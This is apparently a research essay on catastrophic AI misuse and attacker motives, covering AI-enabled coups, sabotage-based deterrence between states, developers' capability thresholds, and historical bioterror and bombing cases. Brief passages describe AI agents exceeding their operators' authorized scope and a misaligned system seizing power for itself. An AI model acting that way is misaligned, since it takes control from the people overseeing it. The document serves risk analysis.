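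A ruler who wants to stay in power may be more dangerous than an outsider who wants to gain it. Suppose a president expects a 30 percent chance of prison or death after leaving office, and a 40 percent chance if he uses human soldiers to cancel the next election. By the rule, he tries to cancel it only if staying in power is worth more than 202. If AI cuts the chance of failure and punishment to 20 percent, canceling the election is safer than leaving office, and he has reason to do it for his safety alone.

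The plotter may also be mistaken about the danger. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, with few humans to control it. That would make it much easier for a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from its operator's, to take power for itself, which would be catastrophic for the plotter as well as for everyone else. The argument is persuasive for a coup that relies almost entirely on AI, and less so for a president who uses AI for surveillance and propaganda but still has a loyal army.

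Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares the seizure of power with other AI disasters caused by human decisions. He ranks war as the biggest threat, moderately plausible and highly severe, because wars have often shown how destructive a new technology can be and because he can identify specific uses of AI that would make war more likely. He rates worldwide totalitarian rule as less plausible and moderately to highly severe, because totalitarian states have been rare and he found no good evidence that AI would give them an extreme advantage. He considers a gradual decay of society more plausible than either, but less likely to be an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential).

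Martin based these ratings on what he calls initial intuition and judgment. He started from a 2019 survey, but it offers limited help because the researchers who answered it reported a median confidence of only 2 out of 7 in their own estimates. The low plausibility of a worldwide regime also does not rule out a dictatorship in one country, and Martin thinks a mild increase in authoritarianism is more likely.

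His scenarios are more useful for showing what the people in them want. In one, an AI company builds a superintelligent system that follows its orders. The company fears that a rival will soon do the same, so it takes over the world first and sets up an authoritarian government to prevent dangerous AI. In another, democratic countries temporarily expand surveillance to stop terrorists and rogue AI, but the measures become permanent. In both, the people in charge believe they are preventing a catastrophe, so warning them about catastrophes may only make them more determined.

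### Attacks meant to stay small

An extortionist wants a ransom, and a saboteur may want to close one factory or embarrass one government. Someone else might attack a system just to show that it is unsafe. All of them need the rest of the world to keep working. They can still cause a disaster if the harm spreads further than they intend.

Martin imagines hackers, backed by a rogue state, who release a computer virus into an enemy's financial system in revenge for an earlier cyberattack. Much of the world's economy depends on AI systems with the same weaknesses, so the virus spreads through banking, health care and defense. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. The hackers wanted revenge on only one country, and they may well have lost access to their own money too.

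The scenario is invented, but computer attacks have spread in a similar way. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the Russian oil company Rosneft. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. If they were right, the attackers hit a company that their own government controlled. The case is evidence that attackers can lose control of an attack, but the world recovered, so it doesn't show that such attacks are likely to bring down civilization.

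AI could make an attack harder to contain. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded the scope their operators had authorized, so a user cannot count on keeping an attack within its intended limits. Some people may not want to limit it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone instructed to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but they argue that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a much more capable agent.

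Governments can also spread the damage by how they respond to an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted cyberattacks to be harder to trace, which could tempt attackers who believe nobody will identify them. As with limited nuclear options, the size of the response depends on what the victim thinks has happened. A criminal who shuts down a military supplier for money might set off a conflict between two governments that had no part in the attack.

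The risk to each attacker may really be small. Suppose one attack in 1,000 spreads into a worldwide catastrophe. An extortionist who knows this, and who would lose 1,000 units in the catastrophe, has an expected loss of 1 unit per attack and will go ahead for a fairly modest ransom. After 1,000 such attacks, the chance that at least one has spread is about 63 percent. This resembles what Bostrom calls a Type-2b vulnerability, in which a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage and the total devastates civilization. His example is a much worse version of global warming. Like drivers who contribute to warming, each extortionist bears too little of the risk to be deterred, although most extortionists do no damage to the world as a whole and one does nearly all of it.

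### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Under MAIM, a government that tries to gain dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage its AI project before it is complete.

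The rivals would have two reasons to act: the leading country could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and do what it liked with the others. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the argument as a forecast that countries will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists and that governments only have to recognize it and keep it stable.

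Sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in an AI system's training. If that failed, a government could move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They also think a country would struggle to protect its project. A data center deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

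Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, countries threaten to punish an attacker by destroying its cities. Under MAIM, they mostly threaten to make a rival's AI project fail, which is deterrence by denial. The rival would lose its investment and some time, but its people and government would survive. The saboteur risks retaliation by a nuclear-armed state. The proposal therefore assumes that a country will give up its bid when the chance of success is low, and that its rivals would rather risk a conflict than let it win.

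A sum shows how low the chance has to be. Take a government that values dominance at 1,000, would have an even chance of achieving it without interference, and feels sure that it can control its AI. It expects its rivals to attack only the project, so it sees no catastrophic cost, and the project itself costs 50. If s is the chance that sabotage stops the project, the government goes ahead when

0.5 × (1 − s) × 1,000 > 50

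The government gives up only if s, the chance of successful sabotage, is at least 90 percent. If the project costs 10, because the data centers would also earn money from ordinary customers, that threshold rises to 98 percent. Below the threshold, sabotage could still delay or stop the project, but the government would try anyway and its rivals would have to carry out the attack.

### Would the threat work?

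Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three researchers at RAND, examined the proposal in a commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of them returned to it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which calls the idea useful and thought-provoking but denies that the basic threat is credible. On this view, neither the United States nor China could strike the other's AI effort hard enough without using nuclear weapons, and a government that used them would bring on itself the disaster it was trying to prevent.

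Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks, some of which could be mistaken for ordinary faults in a complicated computer system. That ambiguity lowers the risk of retaliation but weakens the warning. As Schelling pointed out, people have to receive a threat before it can deter them. Engineers who think their cooling system is faulty will repair it and carry on. But the proposal also calls for both sides to know that the other is ready to commit sabotage, and for this to be common knowledge, so a government could announce its general policy and keep particular operations secret. Its rivals would then have to take its abilities largely on trust.

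Governments also need to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that one another's progress would be harder for them to observe than the proposal acknowledges. If spies notice 90 percent of bids for dominance, and sabotage stops 90 percent of those, only 81 percent fail. That is too few to deter the government whose project costs 50 in the example above.

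False alarms could be worse. Suppose there are 100 large AI projects, two of which are bids for dominance, and spies recognize a real bid 90 percent of the time but mistake a harmless project for one 10 percent of the time. On average they would flag 1.8 real bids and 9.8 harmless projects, so about 85 percent of the targets would be harmless. Each mistake might lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country that had done nothing unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, possibly by AI systems that could check a project without revealing its secrets. Inspections would help considerably if rivals agreed to them, but Hendrycks and colleagues call the technology speculative.

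Better information still wouldn't settle what counts as a bid. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which relies on a clear red line. Everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has happened, while an AI system may become dangerous through many small improvements. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares MAIM with an earlier proposal by AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called in 2023 for an international ban on advanced AI development that members would be willing to enforce by airstrike. That plan assumes governments can watch for a certain level of AI capability and stop a project in time. An agreed ban would at least give every government the same limit, whereas each might choose its own under MAIM.

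*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. It argues that if governments are going to consider sabotage anyway, it is better to have rules that limit it. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise warn that countries may start a preventive war over AGI, especially if the leading country can't convincingly promise not to dominate the others. But Hendrycks and Khoja's reply gives a reason to expect sabotage, and deterrence works only if no one has to carry out the threatened sabotage.

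History gives mixed support to the claim that superpowers won't stay passive. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. They also cite Stuxnet, a cyberattack that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. Superintelligence may threaten the United States far more than a few Chinese bombs did, as a defender of MAIM could argue, but American leaders would have to recognize the difference while the project was still incomplete.

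MAIM is also meant only for governments that behave rationally. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping advanced chips and AI models away from terrorists and small hostile states. Neither measure would do much to stop a president from using AI to end democracy at home. Foreign governments might not see this as a threat to their survival, and some might welcome it.

### Deterring people who expect to escape

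People who want to live and enjoy their winnings have something to lose, so they should be easier to deter than people who want to die. In the earlier example, even a 0.4 percent chance of catastrophe was enough to stop someone who wanted to live. A supporter of the restraint view could reasonably conclude that a clear threat is enough to deter such people.

Deterrence depends on how likely the attacker thinks a loss is, as well as how large it would be. If the attacker sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000, the expected loss is only 0.1. To stop an attacker who values success at 10, a government would have to make the loss many times larger. When the loss is already death or the ruin of a country, the government can add little to it.

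A defender can try to change an attacker's estimate of their chances of escaping the cost. Cold War planners who took nuclear winter seriously would have had less faith in a safe first strike. Someone planning a coup might hesitate after learning that AI systems had disobeyed their operators. But the warning often comes from whoever has the most to gain if the attacker believes it. A government would claim that its submarines can't be found even if they could be, and it can't prove the claim without helping the enemy look for them.

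Some attackers who expect to escape the cost will be right. A well-hidden extortionist may never be caught, and a dictator with an army of machines that obey him may never be overthrown. Accurate information about their chances of escape would only encourage them, so defenders have to make the attempt likely to fail. This is harder when the attacker values success more. In the earlier table, better safeguards stopped the actor who expected to escape and valued success at 10. Someone with the same beliefs who values it at 1,000, perhaps because the prize is control of the world, would still try unless the chance of success fell below 0.2 percent.

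## The case for assessing capability and leaving motive out

Defenders can do much to stop attacks without knowing what the attacker wants. People who would leave motive out of threat assessments ask what someone could do with an AI model, and assume that someone will want to do it.

The largest AI developers come close to this in their safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and how the developer would respond. The main tool is the capability threshold, a description of something a model might be able to do. If tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, the developer strengthens its safeguards or holds the model back. A Google DeepMind vice president said in July 2026 that the company would not launch a model at a critical capability level without appropriate mitigations, and that it had not yet reached that point, according to Axios' *Google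 bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

### How developers describe the attacker

Developers describe attackers in the most detail in their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The table covers OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
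|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert (or the model does the whole job without people) | Develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
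| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs | Develop and use a new weapon that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |

None of these thresholds refers to what the attacker wants, what they expect to lose, or how much they would sacrifice. Google defines misuse risk as the risk that "threat actors" use a model to cause harm, so it assumes hostile intent. The thresholds treat an extortionist and someone who wants to end the human race the same way if they have the same skills and budget.

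In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared the biological thresholds of six member companies in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*. It found that nearly all of them depend on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. The companies have not agreed on what "significantly" means. They all agree that it is important to measure help to low-skilled actors, but only some also have a threshold for experts.

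Assumptions about an attacker's time and money indirectly reflect how much the attacker is willing to commit. The version of Anthropic's threshold in the Forum's comparison assumed an attacker with funding, up to a year to spend and no specialized expertise at the start. Someone who gives a year to such a project is already strongly committed. In the rule for when an actor tries, this means a large k, the ordinary cost of an attempt, but the threshold doesn't specify the B that would justify it.

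Cyber thresholds say even less about the attacker. Google's requires only that a model help enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what the model can do, such as automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, and that Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. It cited internal evaluations and expert assessments, and did not need a theory about who would misuse the model.

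### Judging a model by type of attacker

Anthropic applies its two weapons thresholds in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In its April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7, it judged that the model did not pass the threshold for expert teams and new weapons. For novices and known weapons, it kept the safeguards it had adopted as a precaution for an earlier model in May 2025. Anterola and colleagues quote the company acknowledging that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes this second threshold.

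The second judgment depended on how Anthropic interpreted its own threshold, which then covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave such help if the phrase was read literally. It argued that a literal reading did not match the risks its policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording.

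Anthropic reworded the threshold in May 2026. A model now meets it only if it can stand in for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the system card for the next model, Opus 4.8, notes that Anthropic called this a clarification rather than a change of substance. Under the new wording, a model that only speeds up an expert team no longer qualifies. The threshold now also includes damage comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas the old one required damage far beyond it.

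In a footnote, Anthropic adds that it is concerned with the sorts of teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors." This is the closest the threshold comes to addressing who would try. Deciding whether a team is realistic requires judging which groups would spend millions of dollars on such a weapon, as well as which could. Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy how it made that judgment.

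### Why leave motive out

Motives are hard to observe, as American analysts found with the 2009 airliner plot, and people with the worst motives have the most reason to hide them. Motives also change, as they did among the terrorists Jenkins studied. And an AI developer has to plan for people it has never heard of, whose motives it can't assess.

Experiments can't supply the missing evidence about motive. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) observes that nobody could directly study how the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organization, would use a new AI system without giving it one. But researchers can test a model's abilities before anyone outside the company has access. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions a danger must meet before OpenAI treats a capability as relevant to risk. One of them, that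 the danger be measurable, would be hard for motive to meet.

The best argument is that some releases are irreversible. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the company can't take the copies back. Even if the company knew everyone's intentions on the day of release, it couldn't predict who would lose their job and turn violent three years later, so it has to consider everyone who might ever hold a copy. This argument is weaker for a model that people can use only through the company's servers, because the company can add safeguards or close accounts as it learns more. But it can't take back dangerous information that the model has already given someone.

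Security engineers have long made similar assumptions. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the equipment, as long as the key remained secret. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later recommended assuming that "the enemy knows the system." Cryptographers still define security against an attacker with specified abilities, such as a certain amount of computing power, and assume that the attacker will use them as effectively as possible. A cipher that survives this attacker will also survive one who knows less or makes less effort, whatever their motives.

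Google similarly warns that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, and concludes that tests should be conservative. But assuming the worst has much more serious drawbacks for AI than for ciphers, because a safeguard against the most determined attacker may also block legitimate scientists, whereas a longer key barely inconveniences its users.

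Testing capability is also harder than the argument suggests. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, OpenAI explains that it treated the model as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. Anthropic was similarly unsure about Opus 4.7. A test that finds no dangerous ability may have used the wrong prompt or too few tools, which Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem. Anterola and colleagues add that most biological tests measure knowledge, and that there is no agreed way to test how much AI helps with some of the practical stages that matter most. Capability is still easier to measure than motive, but developers often have to make a cautious guess.

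### A threat model that includes motive

*AI Integrity*, the analysis of hidden tampering with AI systems, gives each actor's reasons for attacking, what would happen to them if caught and, for most of them, how likely they are to try. The developers mostly avoid describing attackers this way. The analysis rates states as the most likely attackers because they want military and intelligence advantages and have carried out similar operations before. Insiders and terrorists are both rated "moderately likely" to try, though terrorists are less likely than states to succeed. Insiders may have ideological aims or grievances, but the prospect of prosecution deters some of them.

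Considering motive helps defenders decide where to spend their effort. *AI Integrity* leaves financially motivated criminals off its list of main threats because ransomware or stealing a model would pay better than secretly altering one. A list based on capability alone would have to include any criminal group with the necessary skills.

Excluding criminals is justified only if the estimate of their profits is accurate. *AI Integrity* mentions that someone could bias a model used by investors and then trade on the resulting price changes, but judges this too difficult for the likely reward. If many more investors came to rely on the same model, the reward could grow, and criminals could become a serious threat without gaining any new skill. The likelihood ratings also have no numbers, so two readers could agree that insiders are "moderately likely" to attack while one expects an attempt every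 year and the other every twenty years.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry proposed a way to bring intent back into the assessment without guessing at it. In their three-stage framework, researchers first ask whether a system can be used for a particular harmful purpose (plausibility), then how well it works compared with other tools (performance), and finally whether people use it that way (observed use). The first two stages mainly concern the system. In the third, investigators use company monitoring, journalism and incident databases to learn what was done, who did it and how often.

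Goldstein and Sastry imagine researchers who worry that terrorists will use a language model to design a chemical weapon. After release, investigators might find that terrorists use it to plan the timing of an ordinary attack, or that the people asking about chemicals work for a government. They might also find one terrorist who asked once, or dozens of groups who ask regularly, which are very different problems. Each of these findings would call for different safeguards, and none could have come from testing the model alone.

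One argument for leaving motive out is the risk of mirroring, the habit of assuming that adversaries will do what the analyst would do in their place. In the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat came instead from criminals who used encryption to hide their activities.

Observed use also has limits as evidence. It is available only after release, and the most careful attackers are the least likely to appear in it. It is much better suited to assessing fraud, which happens constantly, than an attack that might happen once. If serious attempts at a catastrophic attack occur at random and average one every five years, there is an 82 percent chance that none will occur in a model's first year.

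Developers have taken up parts of this idea, but there is little sign that they have adopted the framework itself. Anthropic's policy and the Forum's biosafety brief don't cite it, and none of the biological thresholds in the table depends on observed use. Google comes closest. When it assesses safeguards for a model that has reached a misuse threshold, it may consider how often people have attempted that kind of misuse. The safeguards must be stronger if the record suggests a high likelihood of misuse, and can be weaker if it suggests a low one. This is sensible for fraud or common cyberattacks, but a first year without attempts would be a poor reason to weaken safeguards against a rare catastrophe.

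### The missing number of attempts

A capability threshold mainly concerns the chance that an attempt succeeds, but expected harm also depends on how many people try. Suppose two models each give a novice a 1 percent chance of carrying out an attack that would kill 10,000 people. If two people try with the first model, the expected death toll is 200 (2 × 0.01 × 10,000). If 200 people try with the second, it is 20,000. Both models would get the same test results and reach the same threshold, although the second is a hundred times as dangerous.

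Google's biological threshold refers to expected harm "in reference scenarios," which could specify how many people attempt an attack, but Google's framework gives no such number. Anterola and colleagues tried to convert the companies' thresholds into comparable quantities, but for biology they also didn't assign a value to the number of attempts. Analysts have tried to estimate how many people would attempt such attacks, but their estimates are very uncertain.

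Developers point to that uncertainty as their main reply. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a risk threshold, which sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, would measure risk more directly, but it prefers capability thresholds because future risks are hard to estimate reliably. It also describes its shared threshold as a prompt for further assessment or safeguards, since knowledge alone may not get an attacker past the practical obstacles. On this view, a threshold is a useful warning even though crossing it doesn't show that the danger is real.

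This reply is good as long as somebody makes the further assessment. Anthropic has committed to publishing a report every three to six months on the risk that remains for each threat after safeguards. Those reports would be a natural place for an estimate of attempts, but the policy doesn't require one, so a developer could follow every step without recording how many people it expects to try.

### The attacker behind a novice threshold

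A developer that concentrates on novices when it sets thresholds is acting as if many more novices than experts would attack. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 1 percent and an expert team's from 20 to 40 percent. If 100 novices and three expert teams try, the novices add 0.9 expected successes and the teams add 0.6. If only ten novices try, they add 0.09, and the three teams account for most of the added danger.

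That may well be right, and it fits Jenkins's observation that the people with the least restraint tend to be the furthest from the means, as well as Bostrom's fear that easier technology would put those means within their reach. Google is concerned about actors with modest resources for a different reason, that they are likely to gain the most uplift. But that uplift does damage only if someone who receives it wants to attack.

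The novice threshold is less suited to people who expect to escape the cost. A government program may already have the scientists it needs and want help staying hidden. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a later brief, recognizes that sophisticated actors may be particularly interested in AI agents that make an attack harder to detect or attribute. In the rule for when an actor tries, such help lowers q, the chance of suffering the catastrophic cost. It could lead a cautious government to attack even if the weapon became no easier to make, and a test of what novices can produce would not detect the change.

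Developers can point out that several of them have a second threshold for experts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's would cover a model that could help experts create a dangerous new weapon, but would not clearly cover one that only helped a state use an old weapon without being identified.

Security rules also rest on assumptions about willingness. Google recommends a moderate level of protection against theft for a model that reaches its biological threshold, partly because the actors it would help most probably couldn't steal it from a well-defended company. This assumes that the thief and the attacker are the same. A more skilled group might steal the model for money or prestige and then publish it, and the attacker would only have to download it.

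In May 2025, Anthropic left sophisticated insiders out of one of its security standards. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one didn't significantly affect the risk. But a small number of potential thieves means a low risk only if each of them is unlikely to steal the model, which is a judgment about motive. For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against state-backed teams and its own staff, up to the chief executive. It still makes an exception based on incentives, saying that companies and states bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their models.

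Developers also consider intentions when they decide who may use a model with fewer restrictions. Google is expanding access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners, according to Axios, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests. A company that considered only capability would refuse experienced virologists first, since they are the most able to misuse the help. Developers instead check who these people are and trust that they mean well. This is probably the right policy, because virologists develop vaccines, but it relies on judging their motives, and the company has to keep reassessing those for as long as they have access.

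## What past attacks and recorded AI misuse show about motives

Past cases can show what attackers wanted, whether they expected to survive, whether they meant to limit the harm, and what stopped them. They can't settle who would destroy civilization if they could, because no terrorist has yet had the means. Five cases from before the spread of AI are especially useful.

| Case | What they wanted | Expected to survive? | Meant to limit the harm? | What stopped them |
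|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, 1972 | A few people living in harmony with nature | Yes | No | Discovery of the plot |
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | To win a county election | Yes | Yes | Members turned informant |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | To fulfill a prophecy, remove enemies and rule Japan | Yes | No | Failed attacks, then police raids |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Perhaps support for vaccine research | Probably | Probably | Unknown; the letters ceased |
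| Al-Qaeda's weapons program, to 2001 | To drive the United States out of Muslim countries | Leaders yes, suicide attackers no | Unclear | The invasion of Afghanistan |

The answers about the anthrax letters assume that investigators identified the right man.

### Groups that expected to outlive the catastrophe

RISE came closest to planning the end of humanity. Allen Schwandner, a student in Chicago, wrote a six-page manifesto arguing that people were destroying the planet and that nearly all of them had to die to save it. He did not expect to die himself. A case study quoted in *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013) reports that he eventually wanted the group to have sixteen members, in eight couples, who would repopulate the Earth.

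Tucker (1999), in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*, records that RISE first meant to attack the whole world and later narrowed the plan to five states around Chicago. By the manifesto's own reasoning, killing people in five states would not have saved the planet. The members may have lowered their aims to match their abilities, or they may never have held the original aim firmly. They called off the attack after their bacterial cultures were found, and the two leaders fled to Cuba.

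Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy cult with many trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, hoped to set off an apocalyptic war and emerge as a new Christ, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*. He tried politics first, but after the cult's candidates lost an election to the Japanese parliament, it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and even a machine to cause earthquakes, as Kallenborn and Ackerman recount.

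Prophecy was only one of Aum's motives. Tucker also lists eliminating rivals, stopping an unfavorable court ruling and taking over the Japanese government. When members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995, they were trying to disrupt police raids the cult expected. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands. The men who released the gas got off the trains and left in waiting cars, and the police raided the cult two days later.

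Fear of the police therefore explains the timing of the attack better than the prophecy does. Aum's leaders thought the chance of ruin if they did nothing (r in the earlier rule) was already high, so the threat of punishment did much less to deter them. Japan's leaders reasoned similarly in 1941. An analyst who treated Aum only as a cult that wanted the world to end could have missed the ordinary event that made an attack likely.

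Neither group is a clear example of people accepting the full cost of a catastrophe, because both expected to be there afterwards.

### Attacks meant to stay small

The Rajneeshees followed an Indian guru who had moved to a commune in Oregon. In 1984, members gave 751 people food poisoning at restaurants in a nearby town. Nobody died, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* reports that 45 people needed hospital treatment. It describes the poisoning as a trial for a plan to keep residents from voting. The group wanted to govern the county, so it needed the county to keep functioning much as before.

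The commune also needed to keep the crime secret. Carus (1998) observes in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* that virtually all bioterrorists try to hide their use of biological agents, often because the plan works only if people think the outbreak is natural. Health officials in Oregon at first blamed restaurant workers. Investigators learned the truth the following year, when the commune fell apart and some members talked to them.

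The Rajneeshee case is a good example of the third position, that dangerous people expect to escape the consequences. The group had an ordinary political goal and a plausible way to avoid blame. A severe penalty for poisoning voters would have done little to deter them, because they expected nobody to notice a crime.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, and others named the disease. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible would have had little reason to warn the recipients.

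In 2010, the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines, had acted alone in sending the 2001 anthrax letters. It suggested that he feared for the future of the vaccine program and hoped an attack would revive it. Ivins had killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A scientific review in 2011 found that laboratory work alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

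If the department was right, Ivins wanted the country to be better protected against anthrax and expected to go on working in the field. The anthrax still killed people the letters weren't addressed to, including two postal workers at a sorting center in Washington, which shows that even an expert's attack can exceed its intended limits.

Another microbiologist, Larry Wayne Harris, claimed to be warning the public. According to Tucker, he aimed to alert Americans to Iraqi biological weapons, but he also had links to white supremacists and wanted a separate homeland for whites. The FBI arrested him in 1998 after he talked openly about bioterrorism and made threatening remarks. The anthrax he had was a harmless vaccine strain, but a wave of anthrax hoaxes followed the news coverage. Some of the hoaxers may have learned from the coverage how much fear the word "anthrax" could cause.

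### Dying for a cause and accepting its ruin

The 19 men who hijacked four airliners on September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and intended to die. Osama bin Laden, who sent them, spent the next decade in hiding. Al-Qaeda wanted to drive American forces out of Muslim countries and eventually establish Islamic rule there, so it could succeed only if a large Muslim population survived.

In the late 1990s, al-Qaeda's leaders spoke openly of wanting biological weapons. After the invasion of Afghanistan, American forces found documents and facilities there showing that the group had begun a program to make them. Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, wrote in a 1999 memorandum that al-Qaeda had become aware of such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Public warnings about a weapon can apparently encourage a group to pursue it by raising the group's estimate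 of the chance of success (p).

In November 2001, bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons and was keeping them as a deterrent. Nobody has found evidence that the group had a nuclear weapon. The claim was probably a bluff, but people who threaten retaliation usually have something they want to protect.

A suicide attacker accepts their own death but may refuse to accept the ruin of their own side. The earlier rule treated these losses as a single number. To separate them, let D be the cost the attacker puts on dying, G the cost they put on the ruin of their side, and g the chance that the attack brings that ruin about. If death is certain, the attacker tries when

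pB > D + gG + k

Suppose that p is 0.5, success is worth 100, dying is a loss of 10, the ruin of the attacker's side is a loss of 1,000, and k is 1. If their side is in no danger, the expected gain is 50 and the expected loss is 11, so the attacker goes ahead. A 10 percent chance of ruin raises the expected loss to 111, which is enough to stop them, as is any chance above about 4 percent. A believable threat to their side can therefore deter this attacker fairly easily, even though a threat to their life cannot.

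These numbers are invented, and real attackers can misjudge g badly. Historians disagree about whether bin Laden expected the invasion that overthrew his Taliban hosts. He may have expected a few missile strikes, as in 1998, or hoped to draw the United States into a long war that it would lose, but on either reading he expected his cause to survive.

Most people who have died for a nation, a religion or a movement would have seen the end of the world as a defeat, so the number of suicide attacks is a poor guide to the size of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

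### Two bombings in 2025

On January 1, 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, US Army Special Forces soldier Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. In notes that investigators recovered, he called the act a wake-up call for the country rather than a terrorist attack, and wrote about the burden of the lives he had taken.

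Las Vegas police said Livelsberger had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI replied that the model had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity. He had years of military training, so the chatbot may have saved him time without enabling him to do anything new. He accepted his own death, but nothing in the notes police released suggests that he wanted to ruin his country, which he claimed to be trying to save.

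The attack in Palm Springs, California, on May 17, 2025, had a much more unusual motive. Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic and killed himself. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the attack to his pro-mortalism and anti-natalism, the beliefs that nobody should be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist. The blast destroyed the clinic building. Four bystanders went to the hospital and were later released, according to the Long Beach Post's *Washington man allegedly motivated by anti-life ideology charged with helping Palm*.

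Of all these attackers, Bartkus fits the restraint view least well. He accepted his own death, and someone who thinks it best not to exist might not count human extinction as a loss. But the clinic he attacked had no patients in it that day. A person can want to prevent births without wanting to kill everyone already alive, and investigators have published nothing showing what he would have done with a more destructive weapon.

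The alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, shared the bomber's views. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that the two men met in online anti-natalist forums. The earlier calculation about accomplices assumed that people with a very rare wish are scattered at random and would struggle to find each other. This case weakens that assumption, because an online forum can bring such people together even if there are only a few in each country.

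Park did not take part in the bombing itself. Prosecutors accused him of supplying materials, and he died in federal custody weeks after they charged him, as reported in Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*. No court tested the allegations. If they are accurate, Park was at least prepared to help with an attack that the bomber was prepared to die for.

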